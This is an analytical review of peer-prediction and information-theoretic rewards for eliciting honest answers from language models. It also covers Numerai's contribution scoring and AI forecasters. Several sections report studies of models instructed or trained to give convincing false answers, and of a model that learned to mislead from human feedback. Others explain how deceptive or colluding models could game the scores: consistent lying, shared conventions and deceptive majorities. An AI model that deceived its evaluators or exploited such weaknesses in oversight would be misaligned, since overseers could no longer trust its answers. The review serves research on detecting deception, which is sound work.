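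They also prove that no other equilibrium gives participants a higher average reward. In equilibrium, a participant's average reward is the mutual information between its answer and the target's. Altering an answer can't add information about what somebody else will say, so the mutual information is highest when everyone is honest. However, other strategies can give the same average reward, as the last row of the table shows.

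The theorem includes the same result for experts, but the proof covers only participants. An expert's reward is the sum of its two log-probabilities, so the expert earns the most when answers are easy to predict. In the example, an honest expert averages −1.32 per round with honest participants, but it would earn 0, the highest possible reward, if every participant always said "yes". This doesn't affect the experiments, which didn't train the experts.

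The shared prior is a demanding assumption, because models trained on different data have different beliefs. A second theorem allows the priors to differ if they are independent draws from the same population of beliefs. It averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms, and it guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, nobody expects to gain more than ε by departing from honesty. This requires at least the following number of participants and as many experts:

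(16 × B ÷ ε) × log(B ÷ ε + number of possible answers ÷ δ)

B is the sum of two limits, one on how strongly two participants' answers can be related and one on how much the priors can disagree. If B is 1, ε is 0.01 nats, δ is 0.05 and there are two possible answers, the formula requires about 7,900 participants and 7,900 experts. (The proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, which would raise the figure to well over a million.) The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so we can infer little about it from the guarantee. In practice, scores identified honest participants better in larger groups, and groups of three or more experts tended to do better than their best member.

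### Restoring a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues tested the reward on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. They turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and used the correct answers only to measure the results. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to give convincing false answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one sixtieth the size of each participant.

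The researchers made a Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer had a high peer prediction score and the other had a low one. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

Peer prediction recovered most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, the researchers also built pairs by having a language model grade each answer from 1 to 10. Peer prediction with the 135-million-parameter expert restored more accuracy than grades from either that same model or a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

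The result shows that a very weak model can help separate deliberate lies from honest attempts, at least when three of the four participants are honest. The same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama model, so it seems mainly to have restored answers the damaged model could give before it was damaged. The result therefore doesn't show that the reward can teach a model new facts.

### Weak experts and strong participants

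An ordinary judge has to recognize a good answer, so it becomes less reliable as the models it grades become stronger. Qiu and colleagues report that peer prediction becomes more reliable instead. They prompted the same model to be either honest or deceptive, then fitted a logistic regression to predict from an answer's score which prompt had produced it. A lower prediction error means that the score better distinguishes deceptive answers from honest ones.

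The experiments used participants with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters and experts with 135 million to 7 billion. The error fell as the participants became larger relative to the expert. An ordinary judge's grades were worse than random guesses when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size ratio was more than 100. The pattern also appeared with a model that had not been told to mislead people but had learned to do so during ordinary training on human feedback.

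They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. Testimony changes little for a capable juror, who can work out the answer alone. A weak juror depends on it, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony does a lot of harm. This fits the arithmetic of information gain, because little improvement is possible when the baseline is already high.

The evidence is less clear when the aim is to find correct answers rather than honest ones. The next table shows the correlation between scores and correctness for answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

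| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. That can only partly explain why they are so low, because a score that separated correct from wrong answers perfectly would still have a correlation of 0.80 if scores followed a bell curve and half the answers were correct.

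Size is also an unreliable guide to choosing an expert. In another test with one honest and one deceptive copy of a model, the share of questions on which the honest copy scored higher ranged from 44 per cent, with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 7-billion-parameter participants, to 81 per cent, with a 7-billion-parameter expert and 1.5-billion-parameter participants. The researchers recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so a user still needs some correct answers to set up the method.

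The equilibrium theorem compares what one participant would earn under different strategies. It doesn't imply that an honest participant will outscore a deceptive one. Under a shared prior, two answers help to predict each other equally. In the yes-or-no example, both participants earn 0.307 nats when they agree and lose 0.446 when they disagree. With only two participants, their scores would therefore always be equal, so the gaps in the two-participant test must come from how the expert learns and predicts, which the theorem doesn't model.

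### Peer elicitation games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need an expert. One model generates answers, and three others act as judges that label each answer correct or incorrect. The method rewards each judge according to how its labels relate to those of the other judges over a batch of answers. It then adjusts the judges' probabilities of giving each label, without changing the models' parameters, and uses the majority label as the generator's reward.

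Suppose half the answers are correct and two judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Their labels then form this table of probabilities:

| | Judge B: correct | Judge B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: correct | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Judge A: incorrect | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The determinant of such a table is the product of the two agreement entries minus the product of the two disagreement entries. Here it is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If judge A labeled answers at random, every entry would be 0.25 and the determinant would be zero. It would also be zero for a judge who always said "correct", so agreement alone earns no reward.

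The method splits the batch into two halves, counts the label pairs in each half and pays:

payment = determinant of the first half's counts × determinant of the second half's counts

The two halves are independent, so the expected payment is proportional to the square of the true determinant. Squaring a single determinant would overestimate this on average, because chance variation raises the average of a square.

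*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) introduced this payment as a substitute for ordinary mutual information. Mutual information contains logarithms of the probabilities, so no calculation on a fixed number of tasks can estimate it without bias, as *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains. A determinant contains only products, so four tasks are enough for yes-or-no labels.

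With four tasks, however, the payment is very noisy. In the example, it is 1 about 5.6 per cent of the time, −1 about 2.4 per cent of the time, and otherwise 0. The average is 0.032, and the standard deviation is nearly nine times as large. The expected payment is never negative, but the payment itself can be, contrary to what Chen and colleagues state. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, from 2026, studies how quickly such noise falls as the number of tasks grows.

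Chen and colleagues used three judges with about 7 billion parameters each and batches of eight tasks. The table shows percentage accuracy on four sets of questions. The third column gives the accuracy of the best of four other ways to rank answers, each followed by a majority vote of the judges.

| Test | Best judge alone | Best other method | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
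| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 17.4 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The improvement on MMLU is large, but the GPQA score is still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing on its four-option questions. Most of the change came from the two weaker judges, whose accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from below 60 per cent to about 86. No test rewarded the same three judges for simple agreement, so the results don't isolate the effect of the determinant.

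### The consistent liar

If judge A reverses every "correct" and "incorrect", the rows of the table swap and the determinant becomes −0.09. The payment depends on the determinant's square, which is 0.0081 either way. The payment for a particular batch also stays the same, because the determinants for both halves change sign. A judge who always lies is as informative as one who always tells the truth, since anyone who knows about the lie can reverse it.

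Chen and colleagues acknowledge this exception in their proof. They call the payment "dominantly truthful", a term that Kong's *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) defines by two conditions. Honesty must maximise a participant's expected payment whatever the others do, and it must pay strictly more than an uninformative strategy when the others are honest. Consistent lying can therefore earn the same expected payment as honesty without violating either condition.

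The method therefore depends on how the judges behave at the start. Chen and colleagues assume that each judge begins close to honest and that updates keep it there. They need this assumption to prove that the judges converge to a single honest equilibrium, because swapping all the labels would otherwise produce a second equilibrium with the same rewards.

With one determinant instead of two, a lone liar would expect a payment of −0.09 instead of 0.09. But if both judges lied, the sign would change twice and the payment would return to 0.09. Other payment rules also penalise lying when the peer is honest. In an example from *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), two people label pictures as cats or tigers, and each expects 0.54 for an honest label, 0 for a lazy one and −0.74 for a lie. To rule out a shared lie, a designer needs outside information, such as a few tasks with known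 answers. On ten such tasks, the honest judge in the example would get about eight right and the liar about two.

In Qiu and colleagues' method, an expert could also learn from its three example questions to reverse a consistent lie. A very small model probably wouldn't learn this, so it would treat the lie as an honest answer and the liar would lose reward. This may be another reason that weak experts do well.

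### Shared errors and collusion

Peer prediction rewards whatever answers have in common, including mistakes. Suppose two participants learned from the same sources and always give the same answer, which is right 80 per cent of the time. If the expert can't guess that answer in advance, each earns log(1/0.5), or 0.693 nats, about ten times the 0.066 that independent participants earn. The squared determinant rises from 0.0081 to 0.0625. Yet these two participants reveal less about the truth than two independent ones, as did the earlier advisers who relied on the same source.

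Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the judges' errors are independent once the truth is known. They argue that this follows because the judges are separate models that each process the question and answer on their own. Separation stops the judges from copying each other, but they can still share mistakes learned from similar training data. One judge is the same Qwen model as the generator, and another is also built on a Qwen model.

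To check whether their method merely rewards similarity to an honest majority, Qiu and colleagues repeated the deception tests with participants from different model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. Weak experts still did better in both cases, so similarity to a majority can't be the whole explanation. But these tests used deliberate deception. They don't cover a false belief that every model holds sincerely, and reporting such a belief counts as honest under the theorem.

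Scores tracked accuracy more closely in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method also resisted deception better in science and mathematics. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' beliefs differ less in these fields, but widely shared misconceptions could also make the scores less reliable in other fields.

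Participants might also agree on a convention unrelated to the truth. If all the judges in a peer elicitation game labeled an answer correct whenever it had an even number of words, and half the answers did, they would receive the full 0.0625. Qiu and colleagues' expert offers some protection against conventions based on the question. If it recognized the convention, it could predict the target without help and the source would earn nothing, but a weak expert might not recognize it.

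Their theorems cover only one participant deceiving at a time, and the researchers describe collusion as an unsolved problem. In tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral expert, honest participants scored higher when only one was deceptive, but deceptive ones scored higher when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed with three. The researchers also changed one participant's behavior while keeping the other answers fixed. With the smaller expert, that participant scored higher overall when it was honest, however many of the others were deceptive. This is encouraging for a method that compares several answers from the same model. But the researchers' own training pairs compared answers from different participants, so a deceptive majority could still cause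 the training to reward deception.

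## Is a different contributor worth more to a group than an accurate one?

A group can gain more from a less accurate forecaster than from a more accurate one if her errors offset its own. The factor-voting simulations pointed the same way, but their agents were simple programs. The arithmetic behind the idea applies to any forecasts. If a group's forecast is the average of its members' forecasts, then:

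group's squared error = members' average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and the group's. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (Nobre and Fontanari, 2020) attributes this identity to Scott Page.

Suppose the true value is 100 and Anna forecasts 90, so her squared error is 100. The table shows what happens when one other person joins her.

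| Second forecast | Group's forecast | Average squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 6.25 | 56.25 |
| 120 | 105 | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| 140 | 115 | 850 | 625 | 225 |

The forecast of 95 is the most accurate of the three, but 120 helps the group more because it errs in the opposite direction from Anna's. The forecast of 140 creates the most spread but makes the group less accurate than Anna alone. Nobre and Fontanari point out that the identity doesn't prove that more spread makes a group more accurate, because changing a forecast changes both terms. Moving from 120 to 140 adds 400 to the spread but 600 to the average squared error.

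Nobody knows in advance which way a forecast will err, but a group can learn from past questions whether a newcomer deserves any weight. If the group gives her a small weight w, its average squared error changes by about:

2w × (average of the group's error times hers − group's average squared error)

A newcomer can improve a group's combined forecast, given a small enough weight, if the correlation between her errors and the group's is below the group's typical error divided by hers. A newcomer who is more accurate than the group always meets this condition, however similar her forecasts are. A less accurate one meets it only if her errors differ enough from the group's. If her typical error is 1.25 times as large, for example, the correlation must be below 0.8.

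### How Numerai scores outsiders

In the Belgian wind market, payments for accuracy didn't match the sellers' weights in the combined forecast. Numerai, a hedge fund that trades on outsiders' predictions, has tried paying for contribution directly. Participants use encrypted stock data from Numerai to build models that predict which stocks will do well, and they can stake its cryptocurrency, NMR, on their predictions. The fund trades on the Meta Model, the average of all predictions weighted by stake. Good scores increase a participant's stake and bad scores destroy part of it, so payments also change the weight of that participant's later predictions.

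Numerai's accuracy score, CORR, is the correlation between a participant's predictions and the target. Numerai bases the target on how the stocks perform over the next 20 or 60 trading days and removes the effects of common factors. CORR gives extra weight to the most extreme predictions.

The other main score is meta-model contribution, or MMC. According to Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)*, the company ranks and normalizes the participant's and the Meta Model's predictions, removes the part of the participant's predictions that the Meta Model accounts for, and measures the covariance of the remainder with the target.

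The table shows the removal for four stocks. The predictions are already normalized, and their correlation with the Meta Model is 0.6.

| | Stock A | Stock B | Stock C | Stock D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's prediction | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| Meta Model | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Part to remove (0.6 × Meta Model) | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Remainder | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Outcome | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

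Multiplying each remainder by the outcome and averaging gives an MMC of 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.375 for the original prediction and 0.125 for the Meta Model, and 0.375 − 0.6 × 0.125 is again 0.3. In general:

MMC = own covariance with the target − correlation with the Meta Model × Meta Model's covariance with the target

A copy of the Meta Model leaves no remainder and scores zero, however accurate it is. A random prediction leaves a large remainder but also scores zero on average, because the remainder is unrelated to the target. MMC therefore rewards a prediction for differing from the Meta Model only when the difference helps predict the target. Like the newcomer test above, it measures how a little extra weight on someone's predictions would change the group's performance, but it uses the Meta Model's correlation with the target instead of squared error.

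### The effect on the portfolio

Before the fund trades, a program called an optimizer turns the Meta Model's predictions into a portfolio that meets limits on risk. A model that relies heavily on one known feature of stocks may score well on CORR for a while, but the optimizer restricts bets on that feature, so the model has little effect on what the fund buys.

Numerai therefore introduced a third score, "true contribution", to measure each participant's effect on the portfolio's returns. At first, it rebuilt the portfolio without each participant in turn and compared the returns, a method that resembles pivotal payment. But participants with small stakes always had a contribution near zero, and identical predictions scored differently if their stakes differed. As Numerai explained on its forum, it then switched to the gradient, the rate at which the portfolio's return changes with a participant's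 stake. To make the score less dependent on particular stakes, it repeated the calculation 100 times, each time setting a random half of the stakes to zero, and averaged the results.

Numerai also examined which other scores best predicted true contribution in rounds 272 to 300. The best was accuracy after removing the effect of 420 features in Numerai's own data, and MMC was also useful. CORR on its own rose with true contribution, but it added little once the analysis included the other scores. This is evidence that plain accuracy is a poor guide to what the fund gains, but it comes from Numerai's own analysis of one period.

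### What Numerai has paid for

Numerai introduced MMC in 2020. The first version left each participant out of the Meta Model and measured how much worse the Meta Model performed. Numerai's *MMC(2)* replaced this with the removal method, to give participants a more direct incentive to improve the fund. According to *What's new with the Numerai tournament and comments (April 27, 2020)*, a participant's blog post, payments were to begin on 31 May. Numerai also planned to end a bonus for high-ranking participants.

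Numerai's *MMC Payouts and Other Tweaks* argued that MMC would direct more money to those who contributed most. In the company's simulation, only 37 participants ranked between 200 and 300 would have earned more from MMC than from the existing payments. One participant predicted in *Numerai tournament changes over MMC ranking and leaderboard bonus elimination* (2020) that most data scientists would struggle to earn anything.

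True contribution later replaced MMC as an optional addition to CORR. In late 2023, Numerai announced that it would drop both CORR and true contribution and pay only for MMC. Numerai's *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* gives two main reasons. First, true contribution was hard for participants to understand and depended on optimizer settings that kept changing. Second, because participants could stake on CORR alone, some with large stakes were earning money while making the fund's portfolio worse. Stakes had returned an average of 30.65 per cent over a year in which the fund did poorly.

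Participants objected that accuracy should still count. One warned Numerai that people would stop predicting the target and instead retrain their models every round to chase whatever the Meta Model had missed. The rule that took effect in January 2024 kept a smaller payment for CORR. Numerai, quoted in *Analysis of Numerai Changing Data and Staking Rules* (2024), said it chose MMC because it is more stable than true contribution, participants can calculate it themselves, and the fund's performance had been most stable when it paid for MMC.

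The table shows the rules since then. The last column is the weight on contribution divided by the weight on accuracy. This ratio doesn't show how the money is split between the two, because their scores differ in scale.

| Rounds opening from | Weighted score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2024 | 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC | 4 |
| 1 January 2026 | 0.75 × CORR + 2.25 × MMC | 3 |
| 28 August 2026 | 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC | 5 |
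| 6 November 2026 | 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC | 4 |

Numerai (2026) announced the January 2026 change in its monthly newsletter, and Numerai's *Staking* gives the last two rules. Under the August rule, a participant who stakes 1 NMR and scores 0.02 on CORR and 0.005 on MMC earns 0.135 NMR. The same stake on a copy of the Meta Model with the same CORR earns 0.06 NMR. Numerai therefore still pays for accurate predictions that add nothing, but it pays more when they add something new.

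Numerai's *Scoring* explains that the November rule removes a set of known exposures from the predictions before calculating both scores. Even the accuracy score, NCORR, therefore gives no credit for information in those exposures. In each round, a participant can earn up to twice the amount staked and can lose the whole stake. From 14 November, positive payments shrink if what remains of a model's predictions after the removal changes too much from round to round.

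Numerai has also moved away from portfolio gradients in Signals, a sister tournament that it describes as a search for original signals it doesn't already have. Numerai's *Signals Alpha, MPC, and Turnover* explains that Signals used such a gradient to measure contribution. In August 2026, Numerai (2026) announced a simpler contribution score for rounds from 25 September.

### Original models when the Meta Model does badly

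Participants noticed that MMC could favor near-copies of the Meta Model over original models. In the forum discussion *MMC Calculation "Punishes" Originality During Meta-Model Burns*, they compared two equally accurate models, a near-copy whose correlation with the Meta Model is 0.99 and an original model whose correlation with it is zero. The table applies the MMC formula, ignoring differences in scale.

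| Meta Model's accuracy | Accuracy of both models | MMC of near-copy | MMC of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.01 |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.0001 | −0.01 |

The original model earns more when the Meta Model does well and less when the Meta Model does badly. If the Meta Model's accuracy averaged zero over many rounds, the original model would earn nothing extra for its originality.

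One participant submitted a model and its exact reverse in the same round. The model had an accuracy of −0.015, a correlation of 0.69 with the Meta Model, and an MMC of +0.0027. The reversed model had an accuracy of +0.015, much better than the Meta Model's, but an MMC of −0.0027.

The formula is correct for what it measures, though this result looks like a mistake. Suppose the Meta Model's accuracy was −0.026, which fits these figures. Adding the reversed model at a tenth of the Meta Model's weight cancels some of the Meta Model's bets. The remaining bets are smaller, but correlation doesn't depend on their size, and it falls slightly, from −0.0260 to −0.0262. A fund that kept its bets at the smaller size would lose about 6 per cent less, while one that scaled them back up would lose slightly more. Whether the participants were right therefore depends on how the fund sizes its portfolio.

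Others in the discussion replied that an original but harmful model deserves a negative score. They also doubted that a few bad rounds would affect average earnings.

### Paying for contribution that is already in the group

Another objection is that MMC doesn't reward the people who made the Meta Model good. In *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, a participant pointed out that if the Meta Model predicted the target perfectly, everyone's MMC would be zero, even though Numerai needs new predictions every round. Numerai's staff replied that someone with positive CORR and zero MMC provides no unique signal. They added that scoring each participant against a Meta Model that excludes their own predictions would hardly change most scores, because most stakes are so small, and that participants couldn't calculate such a score themselves without everyone else's predictions.

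Everyone's MMC could be zero even if the Meta Model were imperfect. This would happen if the stakes gave every participant the weight that made the Meta Model's correlation as high as possible, because a small change in any one weight would then have no effect. Removing a participant completely could still lower the correlation a lot. MMC therefore indicates who should have more or less weight, but it is a poor measure of what someone's work is worth to the fund. Paying for CORR as well partly makes up for this.

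Numerai's results are also weak evidence of how well these payments have worked. A company press release reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports a net return of 25.45 per cent for 2024, the first year of the combined CORR and MMC rule. But Numerai also released two new datasets that year, and markets changed. A better test would set stakes on the same past predictions, once by CORR and once by MMC, and compare the two resulting Meta Models on later data.

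### AI forecasts and market prices

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from betting markets, where the price serves as a forecast. It tested whether forecasts from a language-model system added anything to the price. In the system, several agents search the news and forecast independently, a supervisor agent investigates their disagreements, and a final correction moves cautious forecasts away from 50 per cent.

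The researchers then looked for the mix of AI forecast and market price with the lowest Brier score. They tested this on MarketLiquid, 1,610 questions they built from actively traded markets, and FB-Market, 76 market questions from the public benchmark ForecastBench. To score the combination on each question, they set the weights using only the other questions.

| Questions | AI alone | Price alone | Weight on AI | Combination |
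|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarketLiquid | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.106 |
| FB-Market | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.079 |

On MarketLiquid, the AI was less accurate than the price but still received a third of the weight, and the combination was more accurate than either. If the price was 60 per cent and the AI forecast 90, the combination was about 70. The weighted average of the two scores is 0.116, and by the weighted form of the same identity, the differences between the two forecasts brought the combination's score about 0.010 below that average.

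The newcomer test gives a similar result. The AI's typical error was 1.07 times the price's, so it deserved some weight if the correlation between their errors was below 0.94. A weight of one third implies a correlation of about 0.8, so the two forecasts had many of the same errors, but the AI's still added information.

This is good evidence that a less accurate forecaster can improve a strong group, although the gain over the market price was only 0.005. The 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, each tested on five dates, so they provide less evidence than questions from 1,610 separate markets would. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47.

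Leaked information could also explain part of such a small gain, because a search can return a page written after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65 per cent of search results contained leaked information. Removing every suspicious result barely changed the score, but they ran this check on ForecastBench. In a test on live markets, where leaks were impossible, the AI scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, but only 64 of those markets had closed, too few to show which was more accurate.

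On FB-Market, the AI scored better alone than when combined with the price, so the price appeared to add nothing. But the AI may have already used the price. In another experiment on the same questions, it scored 0.085 without access to prices and 0.075 when its instructions included them. The table's score of 0.075 matches the second version. If the researchers combined that version with the price, they counted the price twice, and its real contribution was the improvement from 0.085 to 0.075. The question set is also small, and the interval for the price's weight runs from zero to 0.58.

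Differences between runs of one system can help too. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single forecast scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140, so by the identity the spread among the ten was about 0.0042. The runs used the same model, so averaging mainly removed random variation between runs. On MarketLiquid, accuracy leveled off after about five runs.

### A study that found no benefit from spread

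Nobre and Fontanari found no useful relationship between the spread of a group's guesses and its accuracy. They asked 105 students to guess how many candies were in a jar, and 139 others to guess the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The average guess was too low by 16.5 per cent for the candies, 1.8 per cent for the strip and 28.4 per cent for the book.

One crowd gives only one group result per question, so the researchers drew 10,000 smaller groups at random from each crowd and correlated each group's spread with its error. If spread helped, the correlation would be strongly negative. For the candies, it was between −0.005 and 0.07, depending on group size, and the book results were similar. For the strip, it ranged from 0.28 in groups of ten, where the more varied groups were slightly less accurate, to −0.11 in groups of 60.

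This is a useful warning against choosing people merely because they disagree. But all the groups came from the same crowds, and nobody joined with a different source of information. The strip guesses also roughly followed a bell curve, and in random samples from a bell curve, the spread is unrelated to the average, so the correlation there would probably be small even if people with different information were valuable.

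The measure of spread also matters, because the researchers divided each group's spread by its average guess. The candy crowd guessed too low overall but included some very high guesses. A group that happened to contain several of these had more spread and a smaller error, but it also had a higher average, so dividing by that average hides the link between spread and error. A rough calculation from the published average, spread and skewness suggests that without this division, the correlation between spread and error in groups of 60 would have been around −0.5. This wouldn't show that spread helps in general, because in a crowd that guessed too high, the same very high guesses would have increased the error.

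In the candy experiment, five randomly chosen guesses had a 14 per cent chance of averaging within 5 per cent of the right number. Larger groups were less likely to come that close, because their averages tended to be nearer the crowd's shared error. Adding more students like the first 105 would not have corrected that error. Someone who measured the jar and calculated its volume might have, but only if the group gave her estimate far more than a 1-in-106 share of the average.

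## Do information rewards train better models than accuracy rewards?

On mathematics problems with short answers, models trained with information rewards have so far been about as accurate as those trained with accuracy rewards when they give their most likely answer. The clearest advantage of an information reward is that the model is less often confident in a wrong answer. Algebra helps explain the similar accuracy by showing that crediting each step and subtracting a baseline, which seem to set information rewards apart, change training less than they appear to.

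### Step gains add up to the final score

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 before it starts reasoning, then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 after its first, second and third steps. The steps gain 1.099, −0.693 and 0.981 nats. The total is 1.386, which is also log(0.8/0.2), because each step starts where the one before it ended. In general:

sum of step gains = log p(answer | question, all steps) − log p(answer | question)

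If training treats the measured probabilities as fixed, nothing the model writes can change the last term, so the policy with the highest average total also has the highest average log score on the end result. Rewarding steps changes which tokens get credit, but not which policy is best.

Even the change in credit can be small. Suppose the designer credits each step with its own gain and all later gains. The third step then gets 0.981, whereas a reward for the whole chain would give it 1.386. The difference of 0.405 was gained before the third step began, so that step can't affect it. Subtracting it makes training less noisy without changing the average direction of training.

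The direction changes if each step gets credit only for its own gain. In the earlier example, the search that found a film director's name would get no credit for the biography it led to. The total also stops matching the end result if the designer discounts later gains or shrinks negative ones. If negative gains counted for only a tenth, as in IG-Search, the three steps above would total 2.010 instead of 1.386.

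Better credit can still help a model learn faster, which fits the improvements that turn-level rewards brought to search agents. *IAPO* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, uses information only to divide credit within a response:

advantage of a token = outcome term + α × information term + β × exploration term

The outcome term is the usual GRPO advantage. For the information term, the method estimates how informative each token is by comparing the response so far with and without that token. It then subtracts the response's average and divides by the standard deviation, so the information terms in a response add up to zero. Suppose α is 0.5, a correct response has an outcome term of 1, and two of its tokens have information terms of 1 and −1. Ignoring exploration, their advantages are 1.5 and 0.5. In a wrong response with an outcome term of −1, they would be −0.5 and −1.5,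 so training discourages the more informative token less.

### Why RLP's baseline drops out

RLP rewards a thought for how much better the model predicts the next token with it than a slowly updated copy does without it. For each position, Hatamizadeh and colleagues sample G thoughts and calculate:

advantage = G ÷ (G − 1) × (reward − average reward of the group)

The copy predicts the same token from the same text for every thought, so its log-probability appears once in each reward and once in the average. The two cancel, leaving:

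advantage = G ÷ (G − 1) × (log p with this thought − average log p with the group's thoughts)

The four harmful thoughts in the earlier example have advantages of −0.333, −0.067, 0.067 and 0.333. If the copy had predicted the token one nat worse, their rewards would run from 0.20 to 0.70 instead of from −0.80 to −0.30. Every thought would then count as helpful instead of harmful by RLP's measure, but the advantages and the training update would be the same. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, subtracting from the reward any amount that doesn't depend on the sampled reasoning leaves the average update unchanged.

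Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the baseline copy's lag mitigates reward hacking and that spurious gains fade as the copy catches up, but the published algorithm has no mechanism by which the copy could do either. The algorithm chooses positions at random and keeps thoughts with negative rewards, and the group average removes the copy's prediction before it can affect training. Changing the copy's speed also made no clear difference. The copy can still show researchers whether thoughts help on average, but for training, RLP's reward is just the log-probability of the next token after a thought.

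### What the logarithm changes

The remaining difference from an accuracy reward is the logarithm. If p is the probability of the correct answer, an accuracy reward follows the gradient of p. A log reward instead follows:

gradient of log p = gradient of p ÷ p

The log reward therefore gives a question a weight of 100 when p is 0.01 and 2 when p is 0.5. The middle column of the table shows the approximate effect of dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, when groups are large and the reward is right-or-wrong.

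| Probability of the correct answer | Accuracy reward | Accuracy reward with GRPO's division | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

GRPO already gives somewhat more weight to hard questions, but it can learn from a question only if at least one answer in the group is correct. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, a group of 32 contains no correct answer 72 per cent of the time. Even then, a log reward is higher for a thought after which the model gives the correct answer a probability of 4 per cent than for one after which it gives 1 per cent.

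Training with a log reward also optimizes pass@k for every k at once, with less weight on larger k. This is because the weight 1/p equals 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, and each term is the pass@k factor for one value of k, divided by k.

Information rewards can give the most weight to errors in the training data. If the answer key is wrong, or the model would phrase the answer differently, the model assigns the listed answer a very low probability, so that answer strongly influences training.

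The log reward also favours steady reasoning over riskier reasoning. Suppose one style of reasoning always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, while another gives it 0.99 half the time and 0.3 the other half. The second style produces more correct answers when the model samples (64.5 per cent against 60), but its average log-probability is lower (−0.607 against −0.511).

Partial credit can also slow training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study a simple kind of policy in which an output's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose a model gives a perfect answer 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 10 per cent of the time and a useless one otherwise. If the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, the average reward is 0.06. The mediocre answer's score then rises at a rate of 0.044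 and the perfect answer's at 0.009, so the model shifts mainly towards mediocre answers. If mediocre answers earn nothing, the perfect answer's score rises at 0.010 and the mediocre answer's falls slightly.

Shang and colleagues prove that such a policy can stall near mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. Their experiments show that rewarding partly correct outputs can hurt training when the model produces them much more often than fully correct ones. They didn't test information rewards, but these also give partial credit to a thought that raises the probability of the correct answer only from 1 to 10 per cent, so the same problem could arise.

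### A direct comparison on mathematics

Kwiatkowski and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, with several rewards. For questions with checkable answers, they used MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). Their accuracy reward was 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else.

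The main alternatives use the probability the model gives to the reference answer after reasoning, or the logarithm of that probability, as the reward, so the model doesn't need to write an answer. The researchers also tried averaging each of these over the answer's tokens. Another method, JEPO, averages the reference answer's probability over a group of thoughts before taking the logarithm.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first number in each cell is for answers generated by picking the most likely token at each step, and the second is for sampled answers.

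| Model and test | Before training | Accuracy reward | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 / 10.8 | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 / 16.6 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
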